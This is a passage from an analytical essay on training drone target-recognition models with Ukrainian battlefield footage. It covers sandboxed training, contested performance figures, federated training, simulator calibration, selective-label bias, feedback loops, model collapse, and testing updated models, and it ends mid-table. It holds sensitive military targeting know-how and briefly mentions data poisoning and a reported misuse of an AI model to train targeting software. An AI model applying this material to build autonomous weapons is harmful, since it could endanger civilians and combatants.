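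Reports of a New York Times article from November 2026 similarly confuse videos with frames. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* refers to more than 5 million videos, while Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* has "videos" in its headline and "frames" in its text. The ministry's count of frames is the safest figure, because the ministry runs the platform and has no obvious reason to understate its size. Even so, 5 million well-chosen images could be more useful for training a recognition model than 5 million unsorted videos, most of which may show empty fields.

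### Training on footage that developers cannot watch

UNIAN describes how a company uses Avengers Labs to train its model. The company first decides what the model should recognise and picks a matching set of images, perhaps thousands showing tanks in winter or trucks at night. The model then trains in a sandbox, an isolated computer system from which the company cannot download the footage. Testers count the model's false detections and missed targets. If it does well enough, the company can load it onto an air, land or sea drone.

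*How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes a ministry official as saying that developers submit their code and cannot copy or extract the data. He said the platform follows NIST security guidelines and major firms audit it every year. The company receives the trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Ukraine does not charge for access, but companies must give its armed forces licences for any software they develop with the data.

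The sandbox protects the footage but makes errors harder to diagnose. The reconnaissance drone's developers discovered the problem with camouflage nets because people watched the video. According to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), companies on the Ukrainian platform cannot view the videos. A company might learn that its model misses 30 of every 100 trucks but be unable to see what those 30 have in common. Error rates for each category, such as trucks at night, would help if one of the categories matched the cause. Otherwise the company would depend on the platform's staff to look at the images.

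### Has the data made the models better?

The ministry's main performance claim is that a system trained on the data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, while processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Rozouvan and the Kyiv Independent's *UK gains access to Ukraine's AI battlefield data* (2026) both attribute the 70 per cent figure to the ministry without confirming it.

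The figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a program that marked almost everything as a target would find nearly all the real ones. With 100,000 streams a month, even one false mark per stream would leave operators with 100,000 to dismiss each month. The ministry also doesn't explain how it counted the targets that the system missed, or whether "all enemy targets" means everything visible in the video or only what human analysts noticed.

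According to Slovo i Dilo, the New York Times also reported that a representative of one company said fewer than 5 per cent of its model's detections during training were false positives. A 5 per cent false-positive rate can mean that the model reports a target in 5 per cent of the images without one, or that 5 per cent of its detections are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a tank and the model finds 70 of them. Under the first meaning, it also produces 495 false detections from the other 9,900 images, so only 70 of its 565 detections, or 12 per cent, are right. Under the second, 95 per cent are right. The company's figure also comes from training, where models usually do better than on new data.

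None of these numbers measures improvement. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* claimed that continued training on new data improved detection even of vehicles in difficult surroundings, such as tanks camouflaged in forests, but gave no before-and-after figures. Its count of 12,000 detections a week shows heavy use, but more drones sending video could raise the count even if the model got worse, and several drones might report the same tank. To measure a gain, testers would have to run the old and new models on the same independent test set and report both missed targets and false alarms.

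Both governments confirm that Britain has an access agreement, and developers outside the ministry agree that the data are valuable. It is plausible that models trained on real footage recognise real tanks better than models trained only on synthetic images. But the size of the gain is unknown, so an ally cannot judge how much to rely on the data.

Official accounts of what the models do also differ. The ministry official said in UNITED24 Media's article that the operator ultimately decides whether to attack. The ministry's page describes a common scenario in which a system enters an area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes attacking without an operator's approval, the system is an autonomous weapon.

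### Commercial footage and other countries

Companies also sell access to footage from the war. In June 2026 the US company Enabled Intelligence added over 500,000 hours of labelled drone video from Ukraine to its data library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* reports that approved users in the United States, Ukraine and other NATO-allied countries can obtain it. The company does not disclose who supplied the video, according to RBC-Ukraine, so buyers cannot easily check how the footage was chosen or whether the people who recorded it agreed to its sale.

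At 25 frames a second, the 500,000 hours of labelled footage contain 45 billion frames, and labelling them by hand at ten seconds each would take about 14,000 person-years of continuous work. The labels must therefore cover selected frames or whole clips, or come mostly from software, whose mistakes they may repeat. Access controls don't protect footage already in circulation. A Russian team trained targeting software on scraped Ukrainian combat video, according to CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026), a commentary on a report by the AI company Anthropic.

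The United States has less recent combat footage of its own from such a war, and some of its programmes begin with simulation. NextGenDefense reports that the Army Research Laboratory and the company Duality planned to generate the first training data for a model that detects hostile drones in a simulator, and to test the model in virtual environments before the hardware was ready for field trials. Starting with simulation lets engineers begin early and include situations that nobody has recorded. Ukraine can start with footage from its own drones, but that footage covers only the places where they have flown.

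An earlier American effort, Project Maven, shows that good data are not enough. It uses algorithms to find possible targets in drone footage, and the US military tried it during the war in Ukraine. According to Dir.bg's *Амбициозен американски експеримент тече във войната в Украйна*, which relays a 2024 New York Times article, commanders could see Russian movements and communications in a single picture, but getting that information to soldiers in trenches was difficult.

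Russia also collects battlefield data, but analysts told Euromaidan Press that it was behind Ukraine in organising the data and used a patchwork of systems, mainly at higher levels of command. It had also relied on Western cloud servers, which limited how much drone footage it could keep.

Other countries may gain less from Ukrainian data than Ukraine does. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that the data may be less effective in conflicts with different weapons and equipment, according to Slovo i Dilo. A model trained to recognise Russian tanks in muddy fields may do badly with other tanks in a desert or a city.

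### Federated training

Avengers Labs brings different companies' models to one central store of data, whereas federated training suits data spread over many places. A central server sends the same model to several sites, each site trains its copy on its own data, and the sites send back the updated weights. The server averages them, usually giving more influence to sites with more data, and sends out the combined model for another round.

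For each weight in the model, the calculation is:

new weight = the sum, over all sites, of (images at the site / images at all sites) × the site's weight

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. A base with 3,000 images returns 0.56, and another with 1,000 images returns 0.48. The combined weight is 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.48, or 0.54. The server does the same calculation for millions of weights without receiving any images.

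This greatly reduces transmission time. A model with 10 million four-byte weights takes up 40 megabytes, which the drone unit's 2-megabit link could send in under three minutes. An hour of video would take four hours. Training takes many rounds, so the total saving is smaller, but units can spread the rounds over quiet periods.

Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership in which Scaleout, a Swedish company, will provide federated training and AI Verse, a French one, will provide synthetic images. They aim to improve models for surveillance and drone detection while moving less raw data between sites. The combination makes sense because synthetic images can give every site a common starting model, which local data then refine. Tests would have to show whether this works better than central training on the same images.

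Federated training keeps raw footage at each site, so it cannot be intercepted on the way to a central server or stolen from that server. But the weights each site sends depend on its images, and someone who can compare them with the original model may be able to infer something about what the site has recorded. If the weights from one base suddenly make the model much better at recognising a new type of vehicle, that base has probably recorded one. Engineers can add random noise to the weights, which makes the model less accurate, or encrypt them so that the server can read only the combined total, which adds work.

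The method also makes mistakes harder to find. If one site labels tractors as tanks, or an opponent takes over a site's computer and sends back harmful weights, the people running the server cannot look at the images to find the cause. An opponent who captures a drone carrying the finished model can also test what it recognises, however carefully its makers protected the training data. The same applies to models from Ukraine's sandbox.

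### Calibrating a simulator with mission logs

Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term *real2sim* for work that builds, calibrates or reconstructs simulated content from real-world information. They found such work about as often as work in the opposite direction, which makes simulation results usable in the real world.

Engineers can use mission logs for system identification, much as they use measurements of a drone in a laboratory. Suppose the simulator assumes that a hovering drone drifts 0.20 metres a second for every metre a second of wind. On three missions, winds of 2, 5 and 8 metres a second produced drifts of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.1 metres a second. The engineers choose the value k that makes this sum as small as possible:

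(0.5 − 2k)² + (1.1 − 5k)² + (2.1 − 8k)²

The best value is about 0.25. It reduces the sum from 0.27 to about 0.03, so the simulated drone drifts much more like the real one. As with any correction, the engineers need to check it against different missions.

This calculation works only because the log includes a measured wind speed for each mission. Without it, engineers cannot tell a strong wind with a small effect from a weak wind with a large effect, because doubling the wind and halving k gives the same drift. With the wrong k, the simulator would reproduce these missions perfectly but predict the wrong drift in a storm. Engineers can resolve the ambiguity by adding a wind sensor or using weather reports, but a thousand more logs without wind speeds would not help much.

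Mission records can also replace guesses about how often conditions occur, such as the share of scenes with trucks under netting at dusk. But they cover only the places and times the army chose to fly, so another unit may find a different share.

### Replaying a lost drone

Analysts can also replay a single mission from the records. Suppose the reconnaissance drone runs out of power on the way home. It can fly at 8 metres a second in still air and uses 2.5 percentage points of its charge every minute. A wind of 2 metres a second lets it fly out at 10 metres a second but back at only 6. A low-battery warning appears after 24 minutes, when the drone is 6 kilometres from base and has 40 per cent of its charge left. It keeps flying outwards for another 30 seconds before the operator orders it home, and it comes down 720 metres short of base.

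The unit asks whether an earlier warning would have saved the drone. Analysts first replay the mission unchanged. If the simulated drone also lands about 720 metres short, the simulator has passed a basic check for this flight. The analysts then move the warning two minutes earlier, keep the operator's 30-second delay and simulate the flight home in the recorded wind.

| | Recorded mission | Warning two minutes earlier |
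|---|---|---|
| Charge when the warning appears | 40% | 45% |
| Distance from base at the turn | 6.3 km | 5.1 km |
| Charge left at the turn | 38.75% | 43.75% |
| Charge needed to get home | 43.75% | 35.4% |
| Result | Lands 720 m short | Lands with 8.3% left |

The answer seems to be yes. The replay also shows that the operator, who would likely be accused of reacting too slowly, could not have saved the drone even by responding instantly to the real warning. When that warning appeared, the drone needed about 41.7 per cent of its charge to get home and had 40 per cent. The last moment to turn back was 15 seconds earlier. The fault lies in a warning threshold that ignored the wind, so retraining operators to react faster would not fix it.

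The result still depends on how the operator would have responded. The earlier warning would have given them 105 seconds to order the drone home. If 42 of 50 logged responses to past warnings took less than that, the earlier warning would have saved the drone about 84 per cent of the time. But operators may take a warning less seriously at 45 per cent than at 40, particularly if they have just spotted something interesting. The unit cannot determine this from the logs, but it could test it with real operators at a simulated console.

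### Why a replay becomes unreliable

In the battery example, the altered flight follows the same route home a few minutes earlier, so the recorded wind is a reasonable guide. The average headwind would have to exceed about 3.1 metres a second to bring the drone down. If the altered flight had instead returned along a different valley, the analysts would have had no wind measurements for that route and would have had to guess the wind. The further a simulated drone departs from the recorded path, the more its results depend on the simulator rather than on data from the mission.

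The problem is worse for cameras. Suppose analysts run a new recognition model on the mission's video. They can fairly compare how the old and new models label each image, but not how they would have performed on the mission, because the drone turns back for a second look when its model has low confidence in a label. The old model may have had low confidence about a truck, so the drone circled back and recorded close-ups that it would not have taken with a more confident model. If the old model was confident about an object but the new one is not, the recording lacks the second look that the new model would have triggered.

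A small change in steering also takes the aircraft steadily further from the recorded path. If new software flies 5 degrees to the left of the recorded course at 10 metres a second, it will be 52 metres to the side after a minute and 105 metres after two. If the camera covers a strip 100 metres wide, the recording shows about half of what the camera would see on the new course after one minute and none of it after two.

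Lambertenghi and colleagues call a test closed-loop when the system's actions affect what it senses next. A fixed recording lacks this feedback, and the researchers cite studies in which recorded and closed-loop tests identified different inputs as causing failures. Analysts can restore the feedback by rebuilding the recorded landscape as a three-dimensional scene and generating what the camera would see as the system moves. They must fill in any parts the real camera never photographed, such as the far side of a barn.

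People are harder to reconstruct than buildings. Suppose a truck driver heard the real drone after 23 minutes and drove into a wood. In a replay where the drone has already turned back by then, a driver who follows the recording will still flee. Analysts therefore have to replace the recorded driver with a model of how drivers behave, and the replay's results then depend on their assumptions about drivers. The near-perfect correlation that Luo and colleagues reported for reconstructed drives gives little reason to trust a reconstruction changed in this way.

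Analysts can show these limits by noting when the replay first departs from the record and which later results depend on invented wind, images or behaviour. They should also repeat the replay with different assumptions. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that some simulators give different results even when nothing changes. If the drone ends anywhere from 300 to 1,200 metres short of base over 20 runs of the unaltered mission, an altered run in which it reaches base with 1 per cent of its charge left is weak evidence that the change would have saved it.

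## How learning from its own missions can mislead a system

When engineers retrain a reconnaissance drone on its own missions, the records may be selective. If people examine only what the drone flagged, nobody records the vehicles it missed. Labels are wrong when the outcome report behind them is wrong, for instance when a patrol mistakes a burnt-out tractor for a military truck. Drift is a change in conditions, such as the arrival of snow, that would have happened without the drone. Opponents adapt when they change their behaviour because of the drone, perhaps by hiding their trucks under nets instead of trees. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of data that developers use to train, tune or test a model, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

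Selective records and wrong labels can mislead engineers even if nothing in the world changes. With drift and adaptation, every record may start out accurate and be out of date a month later. With poisoning, someone chooses the errors, so engineers can't expect them to be rare or to cancel out. An opponent who hides a truck to save it also affects the drone's training data, but this is adaptation rather than poisoning because the opponent isn't trying to corrupt the data.

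### A thousand vehicles

Suppose the drone flies over 200 military vehicles and 800 civilian ones. It flags 120 of the military vehicles and 40 of the civilian ones. Recall is the share of military vehicles that it flags, here 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 120 out of 160, or 75 per cent.

The unit checks only the 160 flagged vehicles. If the checkers make no mistakes, they find 120 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones, so they calculate the precision correctly. But the 80 military vehicles that the drone missed never enter the record. The drone flagged every military vehicle in the record, so its recall appears to be 100 per cent.

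Now suppose the checkers wrongly confirm 20 of the 40 false flags. Recorded precision rises to 140 out of 160, or 87.5 per cent.

| | In reality | In the record, all labels correct | In the record, 20 labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 200 | 120 | 140 |
| Military vehicles missed | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |

Checkers can easily make such mistakes, because they may have only distant video of smoke, or may see the drone's label first and look for reasons to agree with it. They can also reject correct flags, which would make the drone look worse than it is. In this example, the drone misses two in five military vehicles, and a quarter of the vehicles it flags are civilian, but a commander would read that it misses none and that seven out of eight of its flags are correct.

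### What retraining on these records teaches

The effect of retraining depends partly on what developers do with everything the drone did not flag. If they leave it out of the training data, the new model gets no examples of the 80 missed vehicles. If most of those were hidden under nets, the model will get better at recognising trucks in the open but keep missing the hidden ones.

The record also overstates the share of military vehicles, which make up 20 per cent of those on the ground but 75 per cent of those in the record. Suppose a military vehicle is twice as likely as a civilian one to produce a particular blurred image. With the real proportions, the image raises the odds that the vehicle is military from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33 per cent. With the recorded proportions, the odds rise from 3:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86 per cent, and with the 20 wrong labels the probability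 reaches 93 per cent. A model trained on these records alone would tend to flag a vehicle that is probably civilian. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real proportions, but they can't get them from the record.

The problem is worse if developers treat everything unflagged as harmless background, because the 80 missed vehicles then become examples of what to ignore. Suppose a better model flags the same 160 vehicles and 30 of the 80 missed ones. Its true recall is 75 per cent and its true precision is 150 out of 190, or 79 per cent. If developers score it against the old record, the 30 new finds count as false alarms and its precision appears to be 120 out of 190, or 63 per cent, so they might well reject it.

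Wrong labels do the most harm when the mislabelled objects have something in common. Suppose the 20 wrongly confirmed vehicles were all tractors under tarpaulins, and that the area contains 50 such tractors. The retrained model learns to treat a tarpaulin as a sign of a military vehicle. It flags 45 of the 50 tractors, along with the same 120 military vehicles and 20 other civilian ones. True precision falls from 75 to 65 per cent, making the drone more dangerous to civilians. But if the checkers again confirm the tractors as military, recorded precision rises from 87.5 to 89 per cent.

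### What selective labels leave unknown

This problem arises whenever an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. An employer, for example, learns how well people work only if it hired them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of diagnosing heart patients from electrical recordings, traces the problem to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. They described how doctors can misjudge the accuracy of a diagnostic test if they confirm the disease only in patients they selected for further examination. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017 under the name selective labels.

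The unit can't calculate the drone's recall from flagged vehicles alone. The drone left 840 vehicles unflagged, and the record doesn't show how many of them were military. If none were, its recall would be 100 per cent, and if all were, it would be 120 out of 960, or 12.5 per cent. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that data of this kind do not determine such error rates without further assumptions.

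*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that allow a single estimate instead of a range. The first is overlap, which here means that every kind of vehicle has some chance of being checked. A unit that never checks unflagged vehicles violates this assumption. The second is that the choice of which vehicles to check depends only on recorded information. An operator who checks a vehicle because of something they heard on the radio violates the second assumption unless they record what they heard.

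If developers let a model fill in the missing labels, those labels would be guesses about the cases on which it has the least data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the rest, and that nobody can assess its accuracy there. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to predicting whether patients with brain injuries will recover, where treatment decisions leave some outcomes unknown. It applies the usual measures to patients whose outcome is certain and compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses for the others. An army could similarly ask analysts to judge unclear vehicles and report those results separately, as long as it did not later treat the guesses as facts.

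### Runaway loops

Selective records do more damage when people also use them to choose where to look next. In the standard demonstration, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer each day to one of two areas, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record, which makes another visit to that area more likely.

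Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other. A sensible force would split its visits almost evenly, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the model sends every visit to the second area. If the two rates are identical, the eventual split depends on chance and on the force's initial records, so the force never learns that the rates are the same.

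The long-run result may take a very long time to appear. If planners use only the latest round of records, the odds in favour of the second area grow by a tenth each round on average and pass 9 to 1 after 24 rounds. If they keep every old record, the odds grow far more slowly. The odds grow faster when the areas differ more. The researchers also ran the model with past police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Under those estimates, one district should have received 57 per cent of the visits when paired with another, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive practically all of them.

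Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the police go, reduced the error without removing it. The simulated force learned roughly the right proportions of crime across areas, though with a lot of noise, when it discounted records from places the police visit often. If officers go to one area 90 per cent of the time, for example, the force discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there. The simulations assumed that both police and residents record crime at its true rate, which the researchers consider doubtful.

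The same could happen to the drone if an army sends it wherever it has previously flagged vehicles. The correction works like the weights in importance sampling and has the same limitation. An analyst can give more weight to data from a valley the drone rarely visits, but no weight can make up for a valley it never visits or a vehicle nobody checks.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

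These loops are a case of what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome that the model was meant to predict. Their 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*, gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data and the way developers measure error meets some technical conditions. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Even when it does, the result may not be the best model available. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. If the coin naturally lands 20 percentage points away from even and a fifth of the forecast feeds back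 into its bias, retraining moves the forecast from 20 points to 24, then 24.8, and eventually towards 25. A forecast of about 33 points would have had the smallest error, because a forecast further from even makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A model's error can therefore shrink because its forecasts have changed the outcomes, even if the model has not become better at interpreting its data.

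Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model and partly on something that the model does not affect, and proves that retraining can recover the second part even when the model's influence is much stronger. In simplified form, each round of retraining gives:

new score = (a × truth + b × old score) / (1 + d)

In the drone example, a is how much the checkers' own observations influence their labels, b is how much the model's score influences them, and d is a penalty that developers can add to hold the scores down. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and there is no penalty. A tractor, whose true value is 0, starts with a score of 0.8, which falls to 0.4 and then 0.2. A tank, whose true value is 1, goes from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.9. The checkers' own observations gradually correct the model. If b were 1, because the checkers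 confirmed every score the model gave, the tractor would stay at 0.8 however often developers retrained. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty makes the scores settle even under stronger feedback, though on a rescaled version of the true values.

The proof assumes that using the model never removes any kind of case from the data, and a unit that checks only flagged vehicles violates this assumption. The drone flags vehicles that score at least 0.5. Suppose a tank under a net scores 0.4. Checking it and retraining the model on the result would raise its score to 0.7, but nobody checks it, so it stays unflagged. Retraining can therefore correct false alarms but not misses.

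### Opponents who respond, and weather that doesn't

Hardt distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones, such as a traffic app's prediction that a road will be quiet, which fails once drivers follow the app and fill it. Opponents' adaptation usually makes predictions self-negating, because a drone that finds trucks under trees gives the enemy a reason to move them. Ukrainian footage shows the results of such adaptation. Resilience Media mentions that developers can now train on examples such as Russian "turtle tanks", which carry improvised armoured shells, and camouflaged launchers for Lancet drones.

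Retraining can lock an army and its opponent into a cycle. Suppose the opponent hides its trucks under trees in March, so developers train a version that detects them very well there but poorly under nets. In April the opponent moves the trucks under nets. The developers retrain on April's records alone, and by May the new version detects trucks well under nets but has lost its ability to find them under trees, so the opponent moves them back. This is the sensitivity that Perdomo and colleagues warn about, since a small difference between the two detection rates can lead the opponent to move every truck. A version that worked equally well for both kinds of cover would break the cycle, but developers won't get it by fitting only last month's data.

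Perdomo and colleagues separate these effects from ordinary drift, which can have any cause. The two are hard to tell apart because a new version may enter service in the same week as the first snow. If snow is the cause, versions that the enemy has never faced should also do worse on the new footage. If the enemy is adapting, performance should start to fall after the new version arrives, mainly on the kinds of cover that version handled well.

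If a system records only the vehicles it flags, and the number of flags falls from 160 to 110 in a month, an analyst can't tell from those records alone whether there were fewer vehicles or more misses. Poisoned data can look like any of the other faults. The Department of Defense requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning.

### Training on a model's own output

Few armies have enough people to label all their footage, so software supplies some of the labels. Developers may also generate synthetic images with models trained on earlier missions. In both cases, a new model learns partly from an old model's output.

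In the best-known warning about this, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text and began to produce errors that the original would never have made, an effect the researchers called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. If one image in 1,000 shows a particular launcher, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly generates 1,000 images, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them shows the launcher. The next model then cannot learn that the launcher exists.

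The degradation was minor when the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that the alarming results came from discarding the old data. They tested language models on children's stories, as well as models that generate molecules and faces. Errors grew when generated data replaced the real data, but when generated data accumulated alongside the real data, the language models did not get worse. Errors in the faces still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

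Later work has mostly refined this answer. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, any fixed share of real data prevents collapse, although learning slows as the share shrinks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses the importance of fresh real data in every round.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) reported a result more worrying for armies in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. They studied organisations that filter generated images by comparing them with their own small, unrepresentative collections of real ones. They proved, for a simplified model, that such filtering can cause collapse even when data accumulate, because it removes whatever the local collection lacks. In an experiment with photographs of animals and vehicles, they measured how far the generated images were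 from real ones after ten rounds (lower scores are better). Choosing images at random gave a score of 106, while three standard filters gave 102, 115 and 116, so two of them did worse than random choice. Two methods that drew on the collections of ten different parties gave 71 and 85. With photographs of faces, however, all three standard filters beat random choice.

These studies mainly concern models that generate text or images, and a recognition model generates neither. They apply most closely to synthetic training images and to simulated landscapes that software builds from mission footage. For labels, the tendency of checkers to defer to the model is probably a better guide to what will happen than these studies.

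### How a simulator inherits the error

Developers use mission records to correct their simulators, but if the records leave out what a system failed to detect, a simulator can match the field data while both are wrong. Suppose a drone searches an area containing 200 military vehicles. It finds 116 of the 130 in the open but only four of the 70 under nets. About 3 per cent of the vehicles in its records are under nets, so a simulator corrected to match those records would use that figure instead of the real share, 35 per cent.

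The developers copy the recorded share of vehicles under nets into the simulator. If they have modelled the nets perfectly, the simulated drone finds each kind of vehicle as often as the real one does. It still finds 86 per cent of all simulated military vehicles, compared with 60 per cent in reality, because so few of the simulated vehicles are under nets. The record contains no misses, so the developers may conclude that the simulator is too harsh and make the simulated trucks easier to see. The simulated recall then approaches 100 per cent and matches the record.

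Holding some missions back for testing does not reveal the mistake if the unit checked only flagged vehicles on every mission, because the held-back missions have no recorded misses either. The Department of Defense forbids testers from checking a simulator against the data used to correct it, but the developers could follow that rule exactly and still overlook the mistake.

A formula by Qiao and colleagues describes a similar problem. They show that a model's real-world error is at most the sum of its error on the filtered data, a term for how far those data are from reality, and a small remainder. Training can reduce the error on the filtered data almost to zero without changing how far those data are from reality. Measuring that gap for the drone requires data that it did not select, such as results from a trial on a range where testers know the position of every truck.

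### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of what the drone did not flag. Nobody has a list of unflagged vehicles, so analysts have to watch random stretches of video and note every vehicle they see. If they examine 100 of the 840 unflagged vehicles, they can expect to find nine or ten military ones. This would put the drone's recall between about 49 and 78 per cent, which is imprecise but enough to rule out 100 per cent. Examining 400 would narrow the range to about 55 to 66 per cent.

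Checking 400 vehicles at five minutes each takes 33 hours of analysts' time, which they can't spend on the current battle. They also have only the video, so they will miss any truck that can't be seen from above. Sending a patrol would settle more cases but would risk lives to improve a statistic. I expect most units to manage the small sample, but few to manage the large one.

Independent labelling can reduce the number of wrong confirmations. A second person labels the vehicle without seeing the drone's mark or the first person's answer, and the unit confirms it only if both agree. If tarpaulins fool the second person half the time, ten of the 20 wrong confirmations remain and recorded precision falls from 87.5 to 81 per cent, closer to the true 75. This doubles the labelling work, and two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake. Outside firms can do the labelling,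 but their staff may not know what a local tractor looks like under a tarpaulin. DefenseScoop reports that one such firm, Enabled Intelligence, labels thermal video from Ukraine.

Developers can weight or exclude doubtful records only if they know where the records came from. The Department of Defense requires "data cards", documents that describe a dataset's sources, collection, labelling and intended use. Each image from the drone should also carry the version of the model the drone was running, the reason someone checked the image, and the probability that it would be checked. Engineers need that probability to apply the kind of correction that Ensign and colleagues used. Recording these details takes time that operators may not have, and it doesn't supply missing data.

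Data from several units and theatres help if the units make different choices about what to examine. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies how to learn from cases that several people selected differently. One unit may check every vehicle near a bridge while another ignores them, so the first unit's records show what the second misses. If ten units fly the same model and check only what it flags, they will all miss what it misses. Data from varied conditions also help. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies* describes datasets of aerial targets that cover different weather, times of day and sensors. Pooling such data requires common labelling rules and a willingness to share sensitive footage, and a model trained on all of it may do slightly worse in any one area than a local model.

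### The case for retraining anyway

There is a serious argument that armies should retrain models quickly and accept the flaws, because a model that nobody updates also makes mistakes, and an opponent can exploit them every day. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* claims that real combat data significantly improve recognition and shorten response times. Euromaidan Press contrasts Ukraine's constantly updated data with the satellite images and mock-up targets that Western developers use. It quotes Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence companies, who says Ukraine's information on electronic warfare is far more current than anyone's in the West. These claims are plausible, though the ministry and Fairlamb both benefit from them. Hardt's result also gives some theoretical support for retraining under strong feedback,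 as long as every kind of case stays in the data.

The argument for updating a model hastily is strongest when conditions change fast. Suppose a model's recall starts at 60 per cent and falls by three points a week without an update. If careful labelling takes four weeks, recall will have fallen to 48 per cent before the new version arrives. A hasty version, ready after one week, might start at 59 per cent when the old model is at 57. Despite its flawed training data, it would find more vehicles in the meantime. If recall falls by only half a point a week, the old model will still be at 58 per cent after four weeks, and the hasty update will bring no benefit.

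Recall alone can't show whether the hasty version is better, because it may find more trucks by flagging more tractors. It may also do well at first and then get worse over several rounds, as its own mistakes become training data. A fair comparison would run the old, hasty and carefully trained versions on the same recent footage, using cases that someone chose at random and labelled without seeing any model's output. It would report missed military vehicles and flagged civilian ones separately, show the results for the kinds of vehicle that the old version missed, and continue for several rounds of retraining. If the hasty versions still missed fewer military vehicles and flagged fewer civilian ones than the others after five or six rounds, the case for speed would be convincing.

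An army can retrain a system on the data it already has while analysts examine a random sample from the same week. It can then use their results to judge the new version and improve the next one. The checks take analysts' time but cause little delay. An army that skips them to save time will have no way of knowing whether its rapid retraining is improving the system.

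## Testing and approving a system that is updated after fielding

When developers retrain the reconnaissance drone's recognition model, the army has many test results for version 1 and almost none for version 2. It could repeat every test, which might take months, or assume that version 2 is at least as good, which may be wrong. To avoid both, testers have to work out how many of the version 1 results still apply to version 2.

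### What the old results are still worth

Engineers can often trace which parts of an ordinary program a change affects. If they correct how the operator's screen displays the battery charge, they have little reason to retest the camera. Retraining a model, however, can change all of its millions of weights at once. A developer who adds pictures of netted trucks to the training data intends to change how the model handles nets, but can't tell from the new weights whether it now handles snow differently.

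DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a particular machine. The army therefore has to test the exact file it will install on the drone.

An update can also invalidate test results for other parts of the drone. Suppose version 2 is more confident, so the drone turns back less often for a second look. Its battery lasts longer, but the operator gets fewer close-up pictures. Earlier trials of how well operators catch mistakes may no longer apply, because they relied on those pictures.

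Engineers can put a limit on how much an update has changed by running both versions on the same recordings. Version 2 can be wrong about an image only if version 1 was also wrong or the two versions disagree, so:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of images on which the versions disagree

If version 1 mislabels 6 per cent of images and version 2 disagrees with it on 0.5 per cent, version 2 mislabels at most 6.5 per cent. If they disagree on 4 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent, which is too loose to be much use, so people have to check the disagreements. This takes much less work than labelling every image, because the versions can differ in accuracy only on images where they disagree. Out of 10,000 recent images, one person could label the 400 disputed ones in a little over two hours at 20 seconds each, compared with 56 hours for the full set. The Department of Defense recommends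 a similar technique, differential testing, which treats differences between similar programs as signs of a fault. Comparing versions can't reveal errors that both make, such as missing the same truck.

Testers should compare each update with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that went through full testing. If an army accepts any update that lowers the test score by no more than one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates in a row could lower it by ten points while passing every check.

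### Better on average, worse in snow

Suppose version 1 labels 470 of 500 test images correctly and version 2 labels 480 correctly. Forty of the images show snow.

| Images | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (40) | 36 (90%) | 30 (75%) |
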